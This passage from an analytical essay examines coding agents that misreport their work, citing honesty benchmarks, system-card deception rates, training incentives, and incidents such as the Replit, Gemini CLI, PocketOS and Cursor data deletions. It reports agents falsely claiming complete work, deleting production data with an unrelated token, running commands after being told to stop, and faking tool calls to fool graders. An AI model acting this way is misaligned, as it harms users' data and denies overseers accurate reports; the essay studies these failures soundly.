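A famous earlier case has the same weakness. Park and colleagues cite an episode of what they consider strategic deception, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle by pretending to have impaired vision. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit, that the researcher did the browsing, and that the prompts and transcript aren't public. The model may still have produced a deceptive message, but outsiders can't tell how far the researcher led it to do so.

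Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that waiting for careful experiments is dangerous if the worst case is bad enough. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one wrong line call. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged the ball, and only further calls will show which. They also consider the objection that a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to deceive. They find such text suggestive but warn that it may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer.

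This seems right about July 2025, with two qualifications. First, scheming is a much stronger charge than most users make. Someone who complains that an agent keeps reporting failed tests as passed isn't claiming that it has secret goals, and so needs less evidence. Second, a handful of screenshots is too little evidence to establish either that the agent lied or that it made honest mistakes. Other researchers are much less hesitant about the general question. *AI Deception*, the survey based on signalling theory, concludes that sufficiently capable systems with the right incentives "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it.

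Counting false reports could provide better evidence than anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues note that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline, because any system makes some errors at random. For coding agents, it would be better to compare how often an agent reports a failed test as passed with how often it reports a passed test as failed. Roughly equal rates would suggest carelessness. If the first rate were far higher, chance alone wouldn't explain it, but the agent might have copied the habit from its training text, where reports of success are common. Such a difference would therefore support functional deception but wouldn't show that the model knew its reports were false.

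### Certainty without evidence

Some philosophers would fault the agent without first establishing that it believed its report was false. Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification but have no view on whether it is true. Carson's definition allows the same verdict. The encyclopedia gives a parallel example of deception from Bas van Fraassen. Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is in fact dangerous. On this view he has deceived her, although he never believed that the bridge was unsafe.

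Calling this a lie stretches the meaning of the word, and the bridge argument is inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia. A more modest view is that Michael was dishonest without lying, because he misrepresented his evidence. Gertrude believed he had some grounds for what he told her, but he had none.

The rollback claim fits this almost exactly, except that the agent said a rollback wouldn't work when it would. The agent already knew enough to say that it didn't know, and that would have been more useful to Lemkin than the answer he got.

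This standard is also much easier to apply than a test for lying, because an auditor can compare the certainty of a sentence with the evidence in the agent's context without a theory of machine belief. If the agent wrote that the tests passed, the auditor can check whether a test result supports that.

An agent that writes "the tests pass" without running them has misdescribed what it did, as well as being too sure of itself. One objection is that this is merely poor calibration, and that a weather forecaster who says 90% when she should have said 70% isn't dishonest. That defense is weaker for a forecaster who makes up a temperature and presents it as a reading. The agent's claim is like the made-up reading because it implies that the tests were run. This is close to Frankfurt's point that a bullshitter misleads people about what he is doing, since the user takes the agent's guess for a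 report.

Another worry is that agents would learn to hedge everything. A report that attaches "this may be incorrect" to every line is no more honest than one with no warnings, because the user still can't tell which lines the agent checked. An agent should state the results of its commands firmly and hedge only what it infers. By that standard, the message that "something happened" to clear the data may have been too vague, since the agent had the evidence to say what happened if its own command was in its context.

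## Experiments on agents that misreport their work, 2025 to 2026

A researcher who runs an agent herself can save its whole context, which Lemkin's screenshots don't show, and check whether it included a failed test when the agent reported a pass. She can also run the same session a hundred times and count the false reports, then change one condition, such as access to documentation, and count again.

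Researchers choose the tasks in experiments, which is a weakness because the rate of false reports depends heavily on the task. An agent that misreports half the time on an impossible task may rarely do so on an ordinary one.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty just ask factual questions and mark the answers, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each test in their benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, works like this:

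1. The researchers write a proposition with a known answer, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. They give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic request in which a false statement would be useful.
3. They ask the model about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
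4. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the results. A statement that contradicts a consistent belief counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not.

Ren and colleagues ran 1,500 such examples on 30 models. Among the ten models in their main list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). If that pattern holds for coding agents, better models will make fewer honest mistakes but won't necessarily lie less.

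These rates describe models under strong pressure to say something false, so they don't measure how often an agent lies to a user who only wants to know whether the tests passed. The benchmark also doesn't count lies of omission, so it would not count the Replit agent's message that "something happened" to clear the data.

One group of MASK examples comes closer to a status report. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples put specific facts in the model's private instructions and encourage it to give the user a false account. The researchers skip the neutral questions for these examples because the facts are already in the context, as a test result usually is when a coding agent reports on it. The big difference is the encouragement, since nothing suggests that anyone told the Replit agent to mislead Lemkin.

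Someone could have tested the rollback claim the same way, by asking the agent several times, in a calm session with the same information, whether a rollback restores the database. Consistent "yes" answers would have contradicted what it told Lemkin, consistent "no" answers would have pointed to an honest mistake, and varied answers would have meant it was probably guessing.

### Tasks that an agent can't finish

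In April 2025 the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that models claim actions they never took. Three weeks after the Replit deletion, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests, that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions or say it had completed tasks it hadn't.

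OpenAI tested whether models misreport their work by giving them coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish. The honest response is to say the task can't be done. OpenAI classified o3's responses as deceptive in 47% of cases, against 17% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. The rates were 61% and 11% when OpenAI broke the models' web-browsing tools, and 87% and 9% when it asked about images it had removed.

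OpenAI defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This includes much that wouldn't be a lie on the traditional definition, since a model may misrepresent its actions through carelessness.

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of problem: impossible coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs. A model could learn to recognise those situations without becoming more honest elsewhere. A sample of conversations representative of real use provides better evidence. In that sample, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

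On an internal data set, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception was more common in that data set than in real traffic, a larger share of the flags in real traffic will be false alarms. The fall from 4.8% to 2.1% is still informative, because OpenAI applied the same monitor to both models.

The measured rate of deception can depend more on how deception is defined than on the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, included an impossible coding task in its evaluations of GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the organisation later adopted a stricter definition of deception for this task, which lowered the rate of covert actions from 57% to 2.1%.

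### Long tasks that an agent could have finished

OverclaimBench, a test that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to Lemkin's project than tests with impossible tasks are. Its tasks are all feasible but tedious, and Lemkin's app could also be built.

Agents had to review collections of files in five scenarios. Two involved documents (a software team's backlog and a set of mathematical proofs), and three involved code. All the files in a scenario fitted in every model's context window. The prompt did not pressure the agent to lie, and it asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

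A program then checked which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had entered the agent's context. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the finished review and judged whether it falsely claimed to be complete, did not mention the gap, or admitted it.

The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the review was misleading, meaning it either falsely claimed to be complete or didn't disclose that it was incomplete.

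| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
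| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% |

Grok 4.6's ranking depends on whether omissions count. It made far fewer explicit false claims than any other model, but it did not mention the gap in about two thirds of its incomplete runs. Judged by whether the user came away with a false impression, it was about as misleading as Claude Fable 5.

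More capable models weren't reliably more honest. Fable 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes as the company's most capable generally available model, misled in about 75% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Opus 5. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports within either the Claude or the GPT family. But more capable models tended to skip fewer files, so their users would still see fewer misleading reviews.

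The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files, such as a security flaw that an agent could find only by connecting several pieces of evidence. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

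In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Agents that had to use them covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these omissions may be unintentional, because a main agent may repeat a subagent's summary without detecting its mistakes. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

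Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to stress thorough reviewing, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus models. The 80% figure is therefore not a general rate at which coding agents mislead people. The result does show that agents can make false reports without pressure or an impossible task, when a job simply takes longer to do than to describe.

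### What false reports get wrong

Experiments can't show what false reports look like in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims from real sessions. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, a category that would include reporting a failed test as a pass. Much more often, the agent claimed too much from a true result. In 56 cases it treated an edit or a narrow check as proof that a feature worked, and in 110 it claimed something was complete when an identifiable part was missing.

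One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real software. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally without hanging. The plugin hung on the next try. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

Some of the misreported checks did not flatly contradict the tool's output. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, which removed the relevant details. According to that line, the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent read too much into this and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

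This fits the best-supported account of Lemkin's unit tests, in which the reported pass was true but misleading. It also suggests that the most damning version, in which the tests failed and the agent reported a pass, would be a fairly unusual kind of false report. However, the count leaves out false reports that no user noticed.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time. The medians were three messages and under six minutes. About 40% of the users' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions, so Lemkin's experience was a common one, though more extreme than most.

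In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This looks like a bias towards reporting success, although an admission of partial completion is also easier to get right, because most software is incomplete in some way.

One of the nine is less clear-cut. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed one of them scoring 36 and 22. This was an ordinary mistake that understated its results on that task. The same report also left out four tasks on which its final version had done worse, an omission that made its results look better.

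OverclaimBench can't measure whether agents overstate their work more often than they understate it. Its judge assessed disclosure only when an agent had skipped a file, so it would not have caught an agent that read every file but wrongly reported skipping some.

### How training can reward guessing

The best-known explanation for confident false answers is that training and testing reward them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank.

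Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to its answer being correct. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A model that replies "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model that is 60% confident that rollbacks don't cover databases would score 0.6 points on average by stating this as a fact, and nothing by admitting doubt. Training that maximises the score will favour the confident answer, and a user who sees only that answer won't know that it had a 40% chance of being wrong.

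Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. The model that is 60% confident now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

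Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code change passes unit tests.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes some wrong answers to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training, before developers refine it. A company's rollback rules are similarly hard to work out from other facts.

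This closely fits the rollback claim, but access to documentation may not completely solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer. An agent that finds the wrong page in Replit's documentation may also be as confident as one that never looked.

The argument is less convincing for false test reports, because a model can usually run a test or look back at the result, whereas it has to guess about a fact it never learned.

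### How training can reward work that only looks complete

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Smyth and colleagues describe how this could produce false reports of finished work:

1. The grader sees a convincing final report but doesn't check everything the agent did.
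2. On an easy task this hardly matters, because the agent does the work and truthfully reports that it is done.
3. On a long or tedious task, doing the work becomes expensive, while a sentence claiming that it is done costs no more than before.
4. A report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims completeness, so the honest report makes honesty less likely in future.
5. The agent often receives a single score for the whole attempt. If the score is high, training reinforces everything in the attempt, including any false sentence.

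Smyth and colleagues present this as a possible explanation and did not test it, but evidence they cite from elsewhere gives it some support. They report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models cheated most on its hardest tasks. The explanation predicts this, since cheating saves the most effort on the hardest tasks.

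Alternatively, the graders may have been fine but the training tasks too easy. If an agent always did the work it reported, training could not distinguish an agent that had learned to finish tasks from one that had learned to claim it had finished them, because the two would behave identically until they were given a tedious enough job. The developer would then need harder training tasks, whereas if the problem was the graders, they would need to see more of what the agent did.

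Both versions describe functional deception, and neither requires the model to intend to mislead anyone. They could explain why the Replit agent reported that its code worked and its tests passed, but not why it was too pessimistic about recovering the data.

### Rewarding an honest admission

If rewards taught models to misreport their work, different rewards might remove the habit. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Its system card reports lower rates of deception than o3's, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much this training contributed.

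This training seems not to have carried over well to incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing it, yet the models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6% of them. The models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one. Nobody ran o3 on the same reviews, so the training may still have helped.

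OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers accidental destruction of data in a separate section from the tests for deceptive behaviour, which is a sensible division after the Replit case. For deception, OpenAI repeated the GPT-5 tests and added two behaviours it had found in an earlier model: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Both are very different from telling a user that broken code works, so a system card's total for "deception" needs to be broken down by behaviour before anyone compares it with Lemkin's complaint.

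Smyth and colleagues report that the Claude 5 system cards include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Both categories are much closer to what Lemkin described.

Anthropic has also compared ways of making models honest, using models that make statements they believe to be false. The best methods it tried were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. Any user can try such a prompt, although Lemkin's typed instructions didn't work very well.

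### Telling ignorance from a knowing misreport

An experimenter can rule out one kind of ignorance by making sure that the facts are in the agent's context, but the agent may still overlook them. If an agent read 30 of 40 files, for example, its context contains no line recording that it skipped ten.

Inattention is a plausible explanation for inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete work reports along with the records of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It missed about 40% of them, but only 13% when given a structured procedure based on their list of common errors. If a model whose only task is to find discrepancies misses so many, an agent writing its own report can easily miss some too.

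But inattention doesn't explain all the results. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent might lose track of one file among dozens, but losing track of nearly everything is harder to explain. These agents may not have consulted their records at all before making the claim, which would make it an unchecked assertion rather than a lie.

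Asking a model the same question several times helps identify guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that vary like this don't reflect a stable belief. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

An agent's reasoning text sometimes shows whether it intended to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports rare cases in which models write that they intend to lie and then do so. More often, they make false statements that serve their own interests without stating any plan to lie. In an April 2026 addition to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors limited to its actions. Still, the absence of a stated plan is only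 weak evidence that a model did not intend to deceive.

All these methods depend on a genuine record of the session. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Some of them expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. An experimenter therefore needs a log that the harness writes and the agent can't edit.

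### An invented test of Replit's explanation

Masad said the agent made the false rollback claim because it lacked the right documentation, and this explanation is easy to test. The following experiment and its results are invented.

A researcher sets up a copy of Lemkin's project with the same models and the July 2025 version of Replit's agent. She empties the database and asks the agent whether a rollback can restore it. She runs the test 100 times with nothing about rollbacks in the context, and 100 times with the page of Replit's guide saying that a rollback reverts database changes. Everything else stays the same. She sorts the answers into correct, false and "I don't know".

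Suppose the agent falsely rules out recovery in 60 of 100 runs without the page and 5 of 100 with it. That fall of 55 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 45 to 65) would be far too large to attribute to chance, so the missing page would be the cause of most of the false answers in this set-up. It would be hard to argue that the agent usually knew the truth and hid it, because reading the page would not remove a reason to hide it.

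The result would make Masad's explanation likely for July 2025 but wouldn't prove it, because Lemkin's session had a history that the copy lacks, including his failed attempt to roll back the code and several days of angry messages. The researcher could add these to the copy one at a time and see whether the false answers return.

She should also read the 5 remaining false answers, because the agent had a page with the correct information when it gave them. It may have misread the page. But if its reasoning text correctly describes the rollback feature and its answer then denies that the feature exists, that is much stronger evidence of a knowing misreport than anything in Lemkin's screenshots.

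If the agent gives about 60 false answers with or without the page, missing documentation is not a good explanation, at least for this set-up. But that wouldn't show that the agent was lying, because it might have ignored the page or decided that the guide's phrase "your entire development environment" didn't cover live data. To find out, the researcher can ask the agent neutrally what the page says about databases. If it explains the page correctly every time but still tells a distressed user that recovery is impossible, that contradiction would count as a lie under MASK. Varying the user's tone would then help to show whether the cause is sycophancy.

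Another useful variation is to give the agent an altered page stating that rollbacks do not restore databases. If the agent then rules out recovery nearly every time, its answers follow the documentation whether the page describes recovery as possible or impossible. The agent isn't using the page if it gives the same answers with either version.

To test Replit's actual fix, she could add a third set of 100 runs in which the agent can search the documentation but has no page from it in its context, and count how often the agent searches before it answers.

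## Later deletions and the agents' admissions, July 2025 to late 2026

Within days of Lemkin's posts, another user lost files to a coding agent and published what he said was the whole session. More deletions followed over the next year. Some are documented by evidence that the Replit case lacks, such as exact commands, system logs and an account from the company hosting the data. The agents also wrote a lot about what they did wrong, but these explanations are much weaker evidence than they seem.

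### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a Mashable report, quotes his description of himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new one. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the sequence that followed:

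1. The agent tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked.
2. The agent moved the files, one after another, to the folder that didn't exist.
3. It listed the contents of the old folder, found no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete.

The agent checked its work before making that false report, but it checked the wrong folder. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had moved safely or vanished. Listing the new folder would have revealed the problem.

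Gupta couldn't find his files and asked the agent to undo the move. It searched for the new folder, couldn't find it, and wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". A longer version of the message appears on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In that version, the agent says that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later commands as successful.

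That diagnosis is sensible and suitably hedged. But the agent also wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure irreversible, right after explaining that security restrictions kept it from looking outside the project folder. It could not have known whether the files were gone or somewhere it couldn't look. The Replit agent had been just as definite in saying that its user's data was beyond recovery. Gemini may have been right, since Gupta couldn't find the files either, but he had at least run the experiment in a separate test folder.

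The cause of the loss is less settled than most retellings suggest. A report collected by the AI Incident Database gives Gupta's explanation that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file overwrote the one before until only the last remained. But in his post, as quoted on Hacker News, Gupta says that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and that his analysis was "written with the help of AI". One commenter objected that `move` stops with an error if it would turn several files into one. Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but that the session showed none. The commenters didn't agree on another explanation.

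The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* nevertheless includes the overwriting, a theory about the AI's mistake that was partly written by AI. The entry also links to what it calls a purported record of the full session, so anyone with a Windows computer can test the theory.

### Claude Code on Linux and Mac

Gupta ended his post by saying he planned to pay for Claude because he wanted an AI that wouldn't accidentally delete his files, and several Hacker News commenters replied that Claude had deleted theirs.

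A more serious case came in October 2025. According to a Docker blog post, developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything inside it, from the top level of his Linux system. The logs showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system files the command wasn't allowed to delete. Weeks later, another developer wrote that Claude Code had "nuked my whole Mac". Recovery failed because the Mac's drive had already blanked the freed space.

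Docker sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, so it has a commercial reason to collect such stories. Wolak's log is still good evidence, because a command running through the whole system would produce this series of errors, and the log doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database to an agent in Cursor, a code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

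1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found login credentials that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
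4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway complied without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, Crane's customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which was missing every reservation and new customer added since then.

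Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He reported that the agent had deleted all the volume's backups too. This matched the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

The customer got its data back a few days later. Tom's Hardware first reported that the database and backups seemed to be lost, then that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full". It quotes a post, evidently by Crane, that relays the news from Railway's chief executive. Railway's Abdelwahab also writes, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data again.

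The accounts differ on what happened to the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request went through an old part of Railway's system that also marked the backups as deleted, which made them "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. Crane's claim that the backups were gone was wrong, though reasonable given what he could see.

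Crane also writes that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available, though he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is still partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A project token could presumably still delete that project's volumes.

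Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, and it now applies the same delay to deletion requests from programs. This should make a repeat much less damaging, even if an agent misidentifies the volume it is deleting.

Crane doesn't accuse the agent of hiding anything. He asked why it had deleted the volume, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed what it should have done beforehand.

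### "Cleanup failed"

Users of Cursor on Windows have reported a different kind of accident. In the forum post *Agent Shell*, a user describes a subagent that converted a spreadsheet and then tried to delete one temporary folder with `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and its contents without a confirmation prompt. A backslash just before the closing quotation mark changed how Windows interpreted the command, and the deletion spread to the whole drive. Windows' journal of file changes recorded about 210,201 deletions in roughly 40 seconds.

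The agent received an error code and a note that the temporary folder still existed, and it took this to mean "cleanup failed". That was true, but it suggests that nothing happened, when the command had erased most of the drive. The error output included paths from the top level of the drive, so the agent already had evidence that the command had reached beyond the temporary folder.

This misreading has no obvious motive, since an agent trained to make its work look successful would be unlikely to report a failure on purpose. More likely, the agent checked the output only for whether the folder was gone. If the Replit agent overlooked its own command in the same way, its message that "something happened" to clear the data could also have been due to inattention.

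Two more posts on the forum describe similar accidents. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user asked the agent to move a project to another drive. The agent moved it, then decided to delete the empty folder left behind, got the quotation marks wrong and erased about 200 GB. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* involves a June 2026 version of Cursor, and a reply to it calls the scenario "familiar" and explains the same quoting problem. These are users' own reports, but the explanation is specific enough for an engineer to reproduce the problem on a spare machine.

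### From "lied" to "confessed"

Most headlines about Replit in July 2025 said the agent lied or covered something up. Crane's headline nine months later said the agent "confessed", and he presented its answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The change wasn't sharp. The AI Incident Database's report on a Gemini incident from the same month as the Replit deletion already mentions a "full confession", and some outlets took their Replit headlines from the agent's admission. But Lemkin saw the lying as part of the harm, while Crane treated the agent's words as evidence against two companies.

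This may have more to do with the users than with the agents. Lemkin had spent a week arguing with an agent about its reports. Crane complained that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that Railway let a single request erase a business's data. He had already contacted lawyers. The agent's written statement that it broke its safety rules would be useful evidence for his complaint, so he would have had little reason to call the agent a liar.

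Saying that an agent lied or confessed assumes that it privately knew why it acted and that its text hides or reveals that knowledge. Lemkin rejected the agent's word about whether the tests passed but then accepted its word about its motives, which is odd because motives are much harder to check.

Some writers were more careful. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them. Vanlightly describes Gemini's trouble as a drift between the agent's picture of the files and their real state, an explanation that requires no motive. Abdelwahab calls the agent a "next word predictor machine", though he also writes that it "decided" deletion was a reasonable step.

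Other users blamed themselves. Grigorev, a Claude Code user, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from "mistakes I made" and add safeguards to their work. His accepting blame doesn't excuse a badly designed product, but he knew what to change without a theory of what the agent was thinking.

### Why an admission is weak evidence of motive

The two main reasons people take confessions seriously don't apply well to a coding agent. A confession is usually against the speaker's interests, so there is less reason to suspect that it's false. The speaker may also know things that nobody else does, such as where a stolen object is hidden.

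Admitting an error has no known downside for an agent, and sycophancy may even encourage it when the user is angry. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which a chatbot agrees that it got something wrong and then makes another mistake. Crane cites a similar case from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. An agent can easily write an acknowledgement or an apology, but neither prevents it from running another command.

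It is also doubtful that an agent's admission draws on private knowledge, because the model generates it from its context, like any other status report. A different model, or a person, could read the same conversation and write much the same thing. If an outsider could have worked out everything in an admission from the transcript, the admission is only a summary of the transcript.

Commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. One thought it pointless because the agent will only play the part of a person answering. Another replied that the agent can reread its context, which may be very long and which some products don't show to the user, so its guess can save time. A third pointed out that the user can read the record too, and suggested testing an AI by writing a fake history in which it did something strange, then asking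 it why. This commenter said the AI invents a reason, such as wanting to see whether the user was paying attention.

That was a forum comment, not a controlled experiment, but the idea is good. A model can't remember its motive for something it never did. If it explains invented actions as fluently as real ones, its fluency is no evidence that its explanations are true. A researcher could ask a model to explain 100 real deletions and 100 invented ones, then ask judges to tell the explanations apart.

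Leading questions, like some of Lemkin's, weaken an admission further. Even "Why did you do it?" assumes that there was a reason.

The strength of an apology also does not show how serious the fault was. One programmer in the thread collected apologies that Gemini had written while repeatedly failing at a coding task in a single session, including "I am beyond embarrassed" and "I have made another inexcusable error". Another complained that Claude Sonnet 4 was relentlessly cheerful whatever went wrong. This contrast suggests that tone depends more on the model's habits than on the size of the mistake.

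In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity had wiped his hard drive. The agent listed several ways he might get his files back, then wrote "I feel useless" and called the damage irreparable, which contradicted the advice it had just given.

A simple calculation shows how much an admission should change someone's mind. Let *M* be the claim that the agent acted from a certain motive, and *A* the event that it later says so. By Bayes' rule,

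odds of *M* after hearing *A* = odds of *M* before × P(*A* | *M*) / P(*A* | not *M*)

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent accused of panicking would confess 80% of the time if it had panicked and 70% of the time if it hadn't. The fraction is then 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of panic before reading the admission should raise that to 22%.

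By comparison, a log written by the harness might include a deletion command in 99% of the cases where the agent ran one and in 0.1% of the cases where it didn't. The first rate is 990 times the second, so finding the command in the log would raise the same starting figure of 20% to more than 99%. The admission would become better evidence only if agents rarely claimed motives they didn't have, which the test with invented histories would help to measure.

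### "Panicked" and "I guessed"

Some parts of the Replit and PocketOS admissions are much easier to check than others.

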